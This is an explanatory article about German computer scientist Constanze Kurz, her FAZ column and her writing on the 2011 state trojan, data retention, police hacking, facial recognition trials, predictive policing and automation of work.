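# Constanze Kurz's column "Aus dem Maschinenraum" and her writing on surveillance, algorithms and AI

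## How a hacker club's spokesperson became a newspaper columnist

Constanze Kurz, born in 1974, is a German computer scientist, author and journalist, and a volunteer spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Europe's largest hacker association. From 2010 to 2019 she wrote a fortnightly column, "Aus dem Maschinenraum" ("From the engine room"), for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), a conservative national daily. Her later writing, much of it for the news site netzpolitik.org, is largely about police use of artificial intelligence and the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

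The CCC was founded in West Berlin in September 1981 and now has roughly 7,700 members. They take technology apart to learn how it works and where it fails, publish what they find, and campaign for privacy and freedom of information. The FAZ has been published in Frankfurt since November 1949. Many Germans regard it as their newspaper of record, and its politics are close to those of the Christian Democrats. A small group of co-publishers, rather than a single editor-in-chief, sets the paper's line and divides the sections among its members, which gives a determined publisher considerable freedom.

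Kurz wrote for the FAZ's feuilleton. In a German newspaper, this section reviews books and plays and prints long essays in which scholars, novelists and politicians argue about where the country is going. The Berlin correspondent Scally, in *Prominent German intellectual dies suddenly*, described the FAZ's feuilleton as a "liberal counterweight" to the paper's more conservative news and business pages. Sundermeier (2014), in *Der Herr des Feuilletons* ("The lord of the feuilleton"), wrote in the left-wing weekly Jungle World that until the 1990s culture had been mere decoration for a paper that fought for free markets.

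Kurz studied economics in Berlin before she turned to computer science, and she wrote her doctoral thesis on voting computers and electronic voting systems. According to an agency biography, London Speaker Bureau's *Constanze Kurz*, she worked at Berlin's Humboldt University from 2005 to 2011 and then managed research projects at a university of applied sciences in the city until September 2014. She also advised the Federal Constitutional Court, which can strike down German laws. According to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Dr. Constanze Kurz*, the cases included ones on voting computers, data retention (telecommunications companies' duty to store records of customers' connections), a shared anti-terror database, provisions about hacking, and the law governing the BKA, the federal criminal police. From 2010 to 2013 she sat on a commission of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on "Internet and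 Digital Society", nominated by the Left Party's parliamentary group. The commission had 17 members of parliament and 17 outside experts, among them programmers, artists, historians, trade unionists and bloggers, according to its draft final report (Deutscher Bundestag, 2013). A membership list, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Zugang, Struktur und Sicherheit im Netz*, shows that Kurz had a vote in the working group on access, structure and security. She also contributed a closing statement to the Deutscher Bundestag's final report, under a heading to the effect that differences and positions had become visible.

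### Why a conservative paper wanted hackers

Frank Schirrmacher opened the FAZ to the CCC. He was a literary scholar with a doctorate on Kafka and had been the co-publisher in charge of the feuilleton since 1994. He liked to take up scientific subjects early and give them unusually large amounts of space. On 27 June 2000 he filled the first six pages of the feuilleton with the letters of the newly decoded human genome. In 2009 he published *Payback*, a bestseller about how a flood of digital information affects the mind, and computers became his main theme.

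According to the obituary *MAN OF THE FUTURE* (Seibt, Augstein and Kreye, 2014), the question behind that work was why people in the information age do things they do not want to do, and how they might regain control over their thinking. Schirrmacher insisted that this was not cultural pessimism. He regarded the computer as "de facto a brain technology" that collided with the European history of ideas. On that view, software belonged in the feuilleton as much as philosophy did.

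A case from 2010 shows what he had in mind. After a volcano erupted in Iceland, authorities closed the airspace over Europe because a computer simulation in Britain indicated that ash might damage aircraft engines. Augstein (2017), in *Reclaim Autonomy*, retells Schirrmacher's article on the episode. By this account, there were no measurements, only the simulation, and every official followed it because nobody wanted to answer for a crash. The worry was that people were involved at every step but had little or no room for judgement once the simulation had produced its result. One can object that grounding aircraft on a plausible warning is ordinary prudence, and Augstein grants that simulations can be very useful.

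Schirrmacher needed authors who could read code to argue such things in detail, so he turned to the hackers. The first of note was Frank Rieger, technical director of a communications security company and a CCC spokesperson from 1990 to 2025. The London Speaker Bureau describes him as a regular author in the FAZ feuilleton. He later wrote three books with Kurz. On 23 January 2010 Schirrmacher followed with an editorial that vehemently called for more digital intelligence in Germany.

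One blogger joked on Twitter that the FAZ was turning into the "central organ" of the nerds, a phrase that in German suggests a party's official newspaper. The joke grew into an essay, which the online forum Edge republished as *The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2010). Edge dates it to December, though its author treats events from early that year as current. The essay's half-serious evidence includes the January editorial, Schirrmacher's full-page defence of nerds shortly before an election, Rieger's article and the genome pages, as well as the motoring section's devotion to detail, the Donald Duck enthusiasts on the staff, and front-page captions short enough for Twitter.

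The blogger welcomed the change because public debate in Germany had catching up to do on digital questions, and thought it superficial to explain the change as publicity for *Payback*. But the blogger also objected that contempt for online culture still showed elsewhere in the paper, and that nobody at the FAZ had said clearly what "nerd" was supposed to mean.

Kurz's column began in the same year. Digital X's conference page *Dr. Constanze Kurz* says it ran fortnightly from 2010 to 2019 and covered security gaps and monopolies in new technology, along with democratic alternatives to them. The London Speaker Bureau gives the same years and frequency. Such biographies tend to draw on what speakers supply, so the two pages may well share a source. Neither gives the exact date of the first or last column.

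Unlike an expert whom editors call in after a scandal, a regular columnist can choose an obscure piece of software or a draft law and explain it before there is a scandal. Seibt and colleagues name Kurz, the computer scientist David Gelernter and the internet critic Evgeny Morozov among the writers to whom Schirrmacher gave a continuous presence of a kind otherwise known only from academic journals. He did the same for at least one other technical outsider, the physicist and financial modeller Emanuel Derman, who started a regular FAZ column in September 2012 with a preface by Schirrmacher (Derman, 2012, *Introduction by Frank Schirrmacher to my Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung Columns*).

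### The state trojan, October 2011

The alliance between the club and the newspaper had its best-known success in the Staatstrojaner affair. The Staatstrojaner, or "state trojan", is software that German authorities use to secretly enter and search a suspect's device.

On 27 February 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court had set narrow limits for such software. Investigators had told the judges that they needed to record internet telephone calls on the suspect's own computer, before encryption made the calls unreadable. The court allowed this "source telecommunication surveillance" only if it was "limited to data from an ongoing telecommunications process" and both technical and legal means enforced that limit, according to the FAZ's account quoted in *German State Malware Cracked and Exposed*, a post on the Canadian legal site Slaw. Anyone who obtained a copy of the program could therefore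 check whether it contained the technical means.

In 2011 the CCC obtained several copies from an anonymous sender. The club had no source code, so its analysts worked backwards from the finished program (reverse engineering). They learned enough to write their own control software that could operate an infected computer over the internet. On the evening of 8 October the Chaos Computer Club (2011) published the program files and its findings.

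The analysts found no safeguard that limited the program to telephone calls. It could download and run any other program, which would let an operator switch on the microphone or camera to monitor a room without a judge seeing the change. Even without additions, the program took screenshots of the browser window, so it captured emails and private notes as well as calls.

The program was also badly made. It sent recordings with weak encryption, using the same key in every version the club had seen, and the commands sent to it were not encrypted at all. Neither end of the connection verified the other's identity. An outsider with moderate skills could therefore take over a suspect's computer, plant false evidence on it, or send the police invented data. All traffic passed through a rented server in the United States, outside German jurisdiction. In 2008, officials had assured the club that they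 would have each copy made by hand for its case and test it exceptionally strictly. Before publishing its findings, the CCC warned the interior ministry so that the authorities could trigger the program's self-destruct function and suspects would not learn of investigations against them.

The next day the FAZ's Sunday edition gave its entire feuilleton to the affair, including pages of the program's code. In *Code Is Law*, Schirrmacher (2011) explained why he was alarmed, provided the club's analysis was correct. He argued that if anyone who knows a computer's network address can place "evidence" on it without leaving a trace, the accused has little chance of acquittal and the evidence has little legitimacy. He also drew on *Payback*, writing that computers are "instruments of thought" as well as of communication, so someone who takes a picture every second as a person composes a text, perhaps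 one they will never send, is watching that person think.

He did not explain why readers should see the raw code when a description would have been easier to follow. The title suggests it was because what the police could do to a suspect depended in practice on this code, whatever the court had ruled. The genome pages of 2000 had worked in much the same way. Hardly any subscriber could read either text, and that was probably part of the reason for printing them.

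The interior authorities and the manufacturer, DigiTask, denied that the program had illegal functions and said that the club had examined an outdated version. On 11 October DigiTask told its government customers that newer versions solved almost all the problems, and it defended the function for loading further code as a "natural need". Several German states admitted that they had used the software. On 26 October the Chaos Computer Club (2011) responded with an analysis of a newer version, from 2010. Outsiders could still control it remotely, load any code onto it and falsify the log that was supposed to prove what investigators had done. Ole Schröder, who spoke for the interior ministry in parliament, had said that officials checked the software for each case to make sure it could do no more than the law allowed. The club asked how they could have tested it thoroughly without the source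 code.

The CCC had the stronger case about what the program could do, because it had published files that other specialists could examine. But code can only show what an operator was able to do, and neither statement cites an investigation in which officers loaded an unlawful module or a court relied on planted evidence. The club also wrote that the judges had forbidden such software in 2008, whereas the FAZ more accurately described severe restrictions. Both statements quote an unnamed speaker, so Kurz's part in the analysis is unclear. State hacking remained one of her subjects, and she contributed to an expert opinion on it in 2017.

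### The charge of a campaign

Slaw described the right-of-centre FAZ and the CCC as an "unlikely partnership" and admired the result. Others distrusted the paper's new enthusiasms. A satire by Sundermeier, in *Bei der Linken abgeguckt* ("Copied from the left"), portrays the feuilleton's editors in November 2012 as newly converted critics of capitalism, entrenched behind rolls of newsprint under Schirrmacher's command.

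The most pointed complaint came in May 2014 from Weiß (2014), a blogger on the digital economy, who accused the FAZ in *Wenn die FAZ über Google auf Englisch* of running a campaign against Google and the other digital companies. He argued that the newspaper had begun to publish these articles in English because it wanted regulation by the European Union, and that it now faced readers less indulgent than the culture editors of other German newspapers. He was responding to an article on Google by the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Weiß quoted the theorist Benjamin Bratton, who criticized the article for "sloppy and fearful analogies" and for presenting platitudes as courage. Bratton objected to the quality of the article, but wrote in the same post that the geopolitics of Google needed a relentless public debate.

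Jakob Augstein, publisher of the left-wing weekly Freitag, gave the fullest answer. He wrote that Schirrmacher had recognised earlier than others how much of life digitisation would affect, and had used his feuilleton to develop criticism of it. Augstein considered this a political project and even a left-wing one, although Schirrmacher was not on the left himself. To show that the alarm had spread well beyond journalists and activists, he cited Heiko Maas, then justice minister, who in 2014 drafted a charter of digital rights under which no human being may become the object of an algorithm.

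Augstein was writing in memory of a man he admired, and he does not really answer Bratton's objection, since articles on an important subject can still be poor. The word "campaign" fits the Google coverage fairly well, if it means repeated articles with a political aim. It fits the state trojan coverage less well, because the opponent there was the government, under a chancellor from the party the FAZ was closest to, and the central claims could be checked technically. Neither Weiß nor Bratton mentions Kurz.

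### After Schirrmacher

Schirrmacher died of a heart attack on 12 June 2014, aged 54. Weeks earlier, he had moved the feuilleton ahead of the business section in the printed paper. Management had already brought in consultants, and Sundermeier, who expected redundancies, doubted that the feuilleton would keep its standing without Schirrmacher.

Kreye (2018), in *Schirrmacher's Heritage*, judged that Schirrmacher's spirit and legacy were "very conspicuously diminished" in the section he had led. Kreye worked for a competitor, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, and had written one of the 2014 obituaries. An earlier review of a Schirrmacher biography, *Machterwerb und Machtmissbrauch* ("Gaining and abusing power") in Politik & Kultur, was less friendly. Its reviewer found his feuilleton wearying because of its focus on scandal and noise, but still wondered whether its decline began with his death. The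 decline may also have had a financial cause. The FAZ's daily circulation fell from about 382,000 in 2007 to 256,000 in 2016, and a shrinking newspaper has less room for six-page experiments under any publisher.

Kurz joined netzpolitik.org at the beginning of 2015 and kept writing for the FAZ. In autumn 2016 she took part in the conference in Schirrmacher's memory that led to Augstein's book, to which she and Rieger contributed an essay on autonomy. Elevate's *Constanze Kurz*, a festival programme for March 2017, describes the column as still running. According to the speakers' pages, it ran until 2019, about five years after the death of Schirrmacher, who had made room for it. Neither Kurz nor the FAZ appears to have publicly explained why it ended.

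## What the column argued about surveillance and decisions made by software

In 2017 Kurz wrote a column about the Network Enforcement Act, which requires large social networks to remove illegal posts quickly. The column's title translates as "Not even the simulation of participation any more". The account below draws on expert opinions, talks and interviews that Kurz published around the same time as the columns, not on the text of any column, so it shows what she argued in those years but not how she put it to FAZ readers.

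### Data retention and "Die Datenfresser"

Kurz was criticizing surveillance before the column began. In *Vorratsdatenspeicherung*, presented at a conference in Berlin in September, Kurz (2007) grouped the planned storage of everyone's telephone and internet connection records with other powers that the state had taken or announced: biometric passports and identity cards for the whole population, automatic reading of number plates, and the secret search of private hard drives. She argued that people who judge each measure by itself will miss what the authorities can do with all of them together.

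Two years later she and Frank Rieger wrote the CCC's opinion for the Federal Constitutional Court, which was hearing complaints against the data retention law. Connection records show who contacted whom, when, and (for mobile phones) from where, but not what was said. *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs zur Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Kurz and Rieger, 2009) describes how an analyst can still use such records to work out networks of relationships, the order in which news travels through a group, and a person's private circumstances. To give an invented example, if someone calls a clinic, then a partner, then a counselling line within an hour, an analyst can guess what has happened without a recording. The court later declared the law unconstitutional, and parliament passed a new one in 2015.

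Kurz and Rieger's first book together, *Die Datenfresser* ("The data devourers"), came out in 2011. According to its subtitle, it explains how internet companies and the state swallow our personal data and how we can regain control of it. Many German critics at the time treated corporate and state data collection as separate problems, one for consumer protection and the other for constitutional lawyers. Kurz and Rieger later described one connection between them in an opinion for parliament. They argued that most online services earn money by analysing their users' data, so providers need to be able to read it, and investigators can demand whatever a provider can read.

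### The case against state hacking, 2017

That opinion concerned the successor to the state trojan of 2011. Since December 2008 the BKA had been allowed to hack into devices to prevent terrorism. In spring 2017 the governing parties proposed extending this power to ordinary criminal investigations. The proposal would let police install software to intercept a suspect's messages under the same conditions as a telephone tap. Only the full online search, which gives investigators access to the whole device, would still be limited to more serious crimes.

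Neumann, Kurz and Rieger (2017), in *Risiken für die innere Sicherheit beim Einsatz von Schadsoftware in der Strafverfolgung* ("Risks to internal security from the use of malware in law enforcement"), told parliament that the plan would make the country less safe. They first asked how the software would get onto the device, which the draft had not addressed. Investigators need a flaw in the phone's or computer's own programs, and the flaws that suit the police best are also the most dangerous. On the industry's 0-to-10 severity scale, a flaw that works only for someone holding the device scores 6.8. One that works over the network scores 8.8 if the owner has to confirm a message and 9.8 if the owner need not do anything.

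The flaw is useful only while it stays secret, because the manufacturer would otherwise repair it. Until then it exists on every affected device, including those in hospitals and power stations. Criminals and foreign intelligence services may discover it too, and each use makes that more likely, since someone may examine an infected device and find the way in. A state that uses such flaws therefore has a reason to leave them unrepaired on everyone's devices, although it also has a duty to get them repaired. Buying them also makes the grey market in security flaws more profitable.

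Neumann and colleagues used the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that had struck Britain's National Health Service, the Spanish telephone company Telefónica, FedEx and Deutsche Bahn, among others, less than three weeks earlier. It exploited a flaw that the American intelligence agency NSA had known about for at least five years. Unknown people stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw, Microsoft published a repair, and the attack came two months after that. By then most systems with the flaw were already protected. Neumann and colleagues concluded that the damage was small compared with what an attacker could have done during the years when the flaw was kept secret.

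WannaCry supports the argument about secrecy, but it also shows that disclosure alone is not enough, since the victims had not installed the available patch. A police force is also unlikely to hold anything like the NSA's stock of flaws, and it can sometimes get into a device by guessing the password or briefly seizing the device. The opinion acknowledges that seizure is possible but considers it laborious and conspicuous. The conflict of interest still remains, because it arises as soon as an authority keeps a single flaw to itself. In June 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court recognised that conflict in a case about a state police law. It held that the state must help protect people's devices against attacks by third parties and needs rules for weighing this duty against its own use of unknown flaws, but it did not forbid that use.

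A second argument was that no program can reliably follow the legal line between intercepting messages and searching a device. People communicate through so many applications that software meant to catch all their messages has to watch the whole device. The authors thought the 2011 trojan's screenshots showed that its programmers had not only broken the rules but also been unable to cope with the variety of programs they were meant to monitor. The distinction between interception and search would matter more once hacking became as easy to authorise as a phone tap. In 2015 courts had issued 21,905 orders to monitor mobile phones, 7,432 for internet connections and 3,332 for landlines, mostly in drug cases. These numbers show how widely the lower threshold applies, but they don't predict how often police would hack, because infecting a phone takes far more work than sending an order to a telephone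 company.

The government again cited encryption as its reason for the law. The opinion replied that investigators had more data than ever: location records, lists of phones near a mast, and "silent" text messages that police send to make a phone reveal its location. This is true, but it only partly answers the government's argument. If a gang plans a robbery in an encrypted chat, its members' movements may identify them afterwards without revealing the plan beforehand. The opinion conceded that some encrypted content stays out of reach, but argued that obtaining it would do too much harm.

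They also set out minimum conditions in case parliament went ahead, borrowing from a proposal by a group in the Italian parliament. The authorities should deposit the source code, and building the program from it should give the same result every time, so that an examiner can confirm that the program on a suspect's computer matches the deposited code. A log that nobody can alter afterwards should record every step from infection to removal. An independent body should certify each version before use, and police officers, not contractors, should install and operate it. The software must also not lower the device's general level of security, a condition that is hard to reconcile with their own account of how an infection works. Parliament passed the law in June 2017. Kurz continued to address the subject, and FIfF-Kommunikation (2019) printed her talk "Virtual burglary – an update on the state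 trojan".

### How facial recognition errs

In August 2017 the federal authorities began testing a different kind of surveillance at Südkreuz, a large railway station in Berlin. Readers need to know how the technology makes mistakes to follow the dispute.

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar it is to the list for another picture. The system reports a match when the similarity exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. Raising the threshold makes the system miss more of the people it should find, for instance because they are looking down or the light is poor, while lowering it makes the system report more strangers who resemble somebody on the list. Reducing both errors at once requires better software or better pictures.

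How well face recognition works also depends on the task. A phone that unlocks by recognising its owner makes a single comparison at close range, and the owner wants to be recognised and can try again. A camera system searching for wanted people compares every passer-by with every face on a list. Suppose the software has a one in a million chance of wrongly matching two strangers. That is excellent for a phone. But with 1,000 wanted people on the list, each passer-by who isn't on it has about a one in a thousand chance of setting off a false alarm, and that chance rises as the list gets longer.

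Because wanted people are rare, even a system with a low error rate can produce more false reports than correct ones. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras in a day and the police are looking for 10 of them. The system recognises 80% of those 10 and wrongly reports 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Number of people | System raises an alarm | System raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought | 10 | 8 | 2 |
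| Not sought | 99,990 | about 100 | about 99,890 |

The police receive about 108 alarms, of which 8 are correct, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% here means that about thirteen out of fourteen alarms are wrong. If a stricter threshold cut the false alarm rate to 0.01% and the hit rate to 60%, there would be 6 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and the system would miss 4 wanted people.

Whether a hundred false alarms a day are too many depends on what the police do next. An officer who compares two pictures on a screen can dismiss most of them in seconds. If officers stop and search each person before comparing the pictures, they search a hundred innocent travellers a day.

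### The trial at Berlin Südkreuz

The BKA had already tested this between October 2006 and January 2007, when it tried three systems on a staircase in Mainz central station with 200 volunteers. Schnober (2007) reported in *In die nächste Dimension* that the systems recognised about 30% on average and that the head of the BKA advised against buying them. According to the more hopeful final report, more than 60% was achievable without great effort, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Schnober took this as a sign that the authorities had not given up on the idea.

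The Südkreuz test ran from 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, according to a government answer published by the Linksfraktion, the Left Party's parliamentary group. Again volunteers supplied photographs and walked past the cameras. FIfF, an association of computer scientists concerned with peace and social responsibility, on whose advisory board Kurz has sat, objected on the first day. Its *Verfälschte Studie zur Tauglichkeit grundrechtswidriger Techniken* (2017) ("Distorted study on the suitability of technologies that violate fundamental rights") pointed out that the police had promised prizes to the volunteers whom the system recorded most often. This gave volunteers a reason to look towards the camera, whereas somebody on the run will wear a cap or stare at a phone. One of the main problems in Mainz had been that people did not look into the camera. The volunteers also did not represent the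 general population. FIfF added that passengers who depended on the escalator could not avoid the marked area, although the police had said that everyone could.

These are good objections to the hit rate, because the set-up probably made it higher than it would be in a real search. They apply less to false alarms, since ordinary passengers had no prize to win.

When the test ended, Kurz (2018), in *Seehofer soll die Ergebnisse des Tests am Südkreuz transparent machen*, interviewed Ulrich Schellenberg, president of the German Bar Association. The headline is a demand that the interior minister, Horst Seehofer, disclose the results. Before there was a final report, his predecessor had announced that he wanted the technology everywhere. Kurz asked whether the experiment's outcome had ever been open, and confronted Schellenberg with a sentence from the Bundesregierung's *Polizeiliche biometriegestützte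 Identifizierung von Personen über biometrische Gesichtsdaten und Echtzeitüberwachung von Verhalten* (2017), an answer to questions from the Greens. The government had written that success did not depend on particular recognition rates, and that it would regard the test as successful if it found "significant added value" for the work of the federal police.

This is partly defensible, because no single percentage can show whether a tool is useful, as the example above shows. But a test cannot fail if no standard is fixed in advance, and Kurz's question exposed this weakness. Schellenberg added that nobody had defined "significant". He also recalled that Anis Amri, who murdered people at a Berlin Christmas market in 2016, had deliberately let a station camera film him, so an alarm would not have stopped the attack. His main objection, which did not depend on error rates, was that in regular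 operation the system would scan everyone without consent or a legal basis. He argued that law-abiding citizens were not obliged to give up their freedoms to make police work easier.

In October 2018 the interior ministry announced an official average hit rate of about 80% and a false alarm rate of less than 0.1%. This was a large improvement on Mainz, and better than the BKA had thought possible eleven years earlier. Critics arrived at a false alarm rate at least five times as high. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* says that the system wrongly identified about one person in 200 as wanted, or 600 a day.

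The two figures can both be right if they measure different things. Hits and false alarms both rise when several products scan the same crowd and an alarm from any of them counts, and both fall when an alarm counts only if the products agree. A ministry that wants to persuade should therefore give both rates for the same arrangement, since a high hit rate from one and a low false alarm rate from the other would not describe any system that can be bought.

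*Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018), by Endstation, a campaign against the trial, went further and argued that the test itself was illegal, because the law on the federal police requires an actual danger and the operators had known of none. The campaign also read the final report as proof that everyone involved had wanted to promote the technology. The argument extended well beyond such groups. Eireiner's *Imminent dystopia* (2020), a study of the press coverage, says the trial set off heated debate about whether the technology was efficient and legitimate.

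Better software would weaken the complaint about false alarms but strengthen Schellenberg's, because nobody could cross a station unrecognised if the system were perfect. The authorities were meanwhile preparing a second test at Südkreuz for autumn 2018, in which software would look for situations such as helpless people or abandoned luggage instead of faces.

### Forecasting burglaries

German police forces were also trying out predictive software. Statewatch's *Neue Technik, alte Ungerechtigkeit* distinguishes programs that estimate where crimes will happen from programs that estimate who will commit them or become a victim. German police began with the first kind. *Vor die Lage kommen*, a report by the think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung written about three years after the practice began, counted six federal states that used such software, mostly to identify urban areas at risk of burglary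 or car theft.

Many of these programs rely on an observation known as near repeat, which is that after one burglary, another is more likely nearby and soon after. The software marks the area, and the police send a patrol. Parliament Österreich's *Algorithmische Polizei* explains that it is difficult to establish whether this works. If the patrol arrives and no crime occurs, the officers may have deterred a burglar, or the forecast may have been wrong. A fair test would have to compare similar areas with and without the extra patrols.

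The sociologists Simon Egbert and Susanne Krasmann at the University of Hamburg studied instead what happens inside a police force that adopts the software. Their study was ethnographic, meaning that they examined the technology through the daily practice of the people who use it. In *Predictive Policing* (2019), they found that forces had introduced the software mainly because rising burglary figures had become a political problem. The software also came with the promise of more effective, even revolutionary, police work. Managers had to win over their officers, many of whom saw it as a competitor to their experience.

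The study concluded that predictive policing is not pre-emptive in itself, although the press liked to describe a police force that is always there before the crime happens. This should reassure people who fear arrests based on a forecast, at least where a program only marks streets on a map. The title of a later article, *Predictive policing: not yet, but soon preemptive?* (Egbert and Krasmann, 2020), suggests that the authors expected this to change. The study's design suits questions about motives and habits, but it cannot show whether burglaries fell.

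### Bias and black boxes

Software that scores people instead of streets can discriminate against them. If it learns from past decisions, it can reproduce the prejudices in them, and the person it rejects may never find out why. Critics of algorithms usually concluded that such systems were less accountable than people. In March 2019 the FAZ's Sunday edition reported an opposing argument by the American computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, that software can make discrimination easier to detect.

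They compare the program with a human decision-maker. A manager who turns down a job applicant can hide the reason, or may not know it. An investigator can examine the data a program learned from and the goal its developers set, and can also resubmit the same application with only the applicant's sex changed, to see whether the score is different. The program has this advantage over the manager only if its developers keep records and a court or regulator can see them. On that condition the argument is convincing, and its conclusion is close to what Kurz and her colleagues had demanded for police malware, that the source code be kept on file and outsiders be allowed to examine it.

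The writer Kathrin Passig attacked the vocabulary of the debate in *50 Jahre Black Box* ("50 years of the black box"), a 2017 essay in the monthly magazine Merkur. A black box is a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs. Passig had used the phrase for Netflix's film recommendations in 2012 and had come to regret it. She also complained that "algorithm" had once meant a clearly defined recipe, but people now used it for any large piece of software because it sounded more sinister.

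Kurz argued that there was never a golden age of transparent software. In 1967 Marvin Minsky described programmers who could no longer predict what their own code would do, and in 1976 Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to incomprehensible programs. Weizenbaum thought nobody could understand a simulation of the world economy that had some 10,000 lines of code, and by 2013 an average iPhone app was about five times as long. In her view, machine learning had therefore not created the problem, and going back to older methods would not solve it.

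Passig also put little trust in explanations. She described a program that identifies birds in photographs and adds a sentence about the yellow body and the black crown. One system names the bird and a second finds a description to match, so the sentence does not describe how the first system reached its result. People are little better, since a bookseller who recommends a novel will give reasons that may be unrelated to the real ones. Passig preferred the methods of aviation, where separate teams write different programs for the same task and the majority overrules the one that deviates. Engineers there also test a system with many cases, including absurd ones. She returned to Schirrmacher's example of the volcanic ash as well, arguing that without a second, otherwise identical world, nobody can find out whether closing the airspace saved lives.

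The essay argues persuasively that opacity is neither new nor peculiar to software. It answers critics of state surveillance less well, for a reason Passig herself gave. Airlines have to take safety seriously because a crash is visible and passengers can switch to a competitor. But a prisoner cannot choose the software that estimates the risk of reoffending, citizens cannot easily change their state, and Germany has only one Schufa, the credit agency whose scores help decide who gets a loan. Each mistake affects one person, who may not know that others have been affected too. The makers therefore have less reason to test thoroughly, and someone outside has to be able to force them to.

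## Automation, work and the limits of AI, 2013 to 2019

Kurz's second book with Frank Rieger, *Arbeitsfrei* (2013), is about software that does people's jobs. The title is the everyday German word for having the day off, but it can also describe a factory without workers. Kurz and Rieger toured farms, mills, factories and laboratories to see how much human labour was left in them. They compared their approach to that of a hacker, who analyses a system before trying to put it to use.

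### From the farm to the loaf

The first half of the book traces how bread is made. It starts on a farm, then moves to the factory that builds combine harvesters, the mills, the firms that equip the mills, and the bakeries. Other chapters cover almost deserted printing works, an oil refinery and automated warehouses, because a loaf needs packaging, energy and transport. Kurz and Rieger chose food because the industry had already gone through changes that they thought many others still faced.

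Kurz and Rieger's clearest example is farming. At the start of the nineteenth century, a farmer with a steel plough and a horse could feed a handful of people, but by 2013 a farmer could feed hundreds. A hundred and fifty years ago, more than half of all adults in Germany worked on farms or in mills and bakeries. Fewer than 5% now work in agriculture, although the country is still a major producer. Kurz and Rieger expected similar changes in a great many other occupations, but much faster and more radical.

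They argued that a job disappears once a machine costs less than a worker needs to live on, because wages have to cover at least that much. Companies often rearrange the whole process to suit the machine, as a bread factory does when it replaces the baker's table with a production line. An occupation can therefore disappear even if no robot could do the work the way a person did.

Kurz and Rieger recognised that machines can increase the demand for labour. Their example is the cotton gin of 1793, which combs the seeds out of harvested cotton. By their account, a slave needed a ten-hour day to clean one pound by hand, and the machine raised output up to 25-fold. Cotton became so profitable that planters in the American South opened up vast new fields and the number of slaves multiplied. The book says the transport of new slaves from Africa rose year after year, but the United States banned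 the trade from 1808, and slavery then grew mainly through births and sales within the country. This error does not undermine the economic point that when one step of production becomes cheap, demand for labour in the other steps can rise sharply, and the existing distribution of power decides who benefits.

The second half of the book covers driverless cars, drones, more flexible robots and finally "the automation of the mind". Kurz and Rieger included mental work because techniques long confined to the laboratory were becoming practical, thanks to faster processors, better algorithms and the masses of data from digitisation. They expected many small programs, each "dumber" than a brain but far faster and more efficient, rather than the thinking machines of science fiction.

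### Sharing the gains

They hoped machines would take over monotonous and dangerous work and leave people with more interesting and responsible tasks. But they often saw the reverse, with skilled workers reduced to feeding a machine at its pace while their knowledge was lost. They thought the outcome depended on social conditions and ended the book with ideas on how to create the right ones.

Rieger had already proposed a mechanism in a 2012 FAZ article whose title translates as "An automation dividend for all: robots must secure our pensions". German employers and employees pay for state pensions largely through contributions on wages, so a company that replaces an employee with a machine also stops paying contributions for that job. Rieger wanted to shift the burden gradually from human labour to the work of machines. Martin (2015), who summarised the proposal for an international basic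 income network, noted that money would not be enough, because many people become depressed or bored without regular and preferably meaningful activity, and that they would find plenty to do in social work, the arts, and the revival of towns and landscapes, which the market does not reward properly.

Deciding what to tax is difficult. Combine harvesters replace farmhands and spreadsheets replace clerks, but nobody can say how many, and a tax on machines also discourages companies from buying the ones that make everyone richer. One alternative is to give employees shares in their companies, so that they receive part of the profit when machines do more of the work. That would do little for people who have already lost their jobs, or who work for a school or a hospital.

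The book was a bestseller, according to *Frank Rieger*, a biography published by the transmediale festival. Hans Hütt reviewed it in December 2013 for the taz, a left-wing Berlin daily, which announced it as the futuristic manifesto of the twenty-first century. This is high praise but an odd label, because the two authors said their motive was curiosity about how the world works. The taz also had a prior connection to them, having printed an article of theirs ten weeks earlier. In May 2014 its columnist Ilija Trojanow called machines humanity's great chance, provided they did not belong to a few individuals.

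### A robot with a face

The authors' own article, published in the taz on 13 October 2013 under a headline that translates as "The automaton looks sad", was about a robot named Baxter. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, developed Baxter at his company Rethink Robotics. According to *Professor emeritus Rodney Brooks refines the sequel to iRobot* in MIT News, Baxter did simple assembly-line tasks such as packing and unpacking, and could work safely next to people. Older industrial robots usually stood behind a fence and repeated movements that a specialist had programmed. A worker could teach Baxter a task by demonstrating it, and a face drawn on its screen showed colleagues when something had gone wrong.

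Baxter was a good example for the book's argument because it made automation cheaper. The factory needed neither a programmer for each new task nor a separate space for the robot. In *Arbeitsfrei* Kurz and Rieger wrote that such machines would become people's direct colleagues and also their competitors. The article overestimated Baxter's prospects, since its maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in October 2018. Even a robot that is easy to teach has to be quick and precise enough to justify its cost.

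Kurz continued to speak about the subject, for instance on DW's television programme *Talking Germany* in 2015, where she discussed how robotics was changing people's lives.

### Autonomy and the "creepy line"

In 2010 Eric Schmidt, then head of Google, said that the company's policy was to get right up to the "creepy line" and not cross it. Kurz and Rieger used the phrase in the title of their essay "Autonomy and the capacity to act in the digital world: Crossing the 'creepy line'?" The essay opens the section on the power of digital corporations in the volume that Augstein edited after the 2016 conference in Schirrmacher's memory. Its title pairs autonomy with the capacity to act, which suggests that autonomy requires people to be able to carry out their decisions as well as make them.

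Schmidt's line does little to protect autonomy in this sense, because the company draws it and because it depends on people finding something creepy. They can only do that if they notice it, and a customer may never learn of a score, for example.

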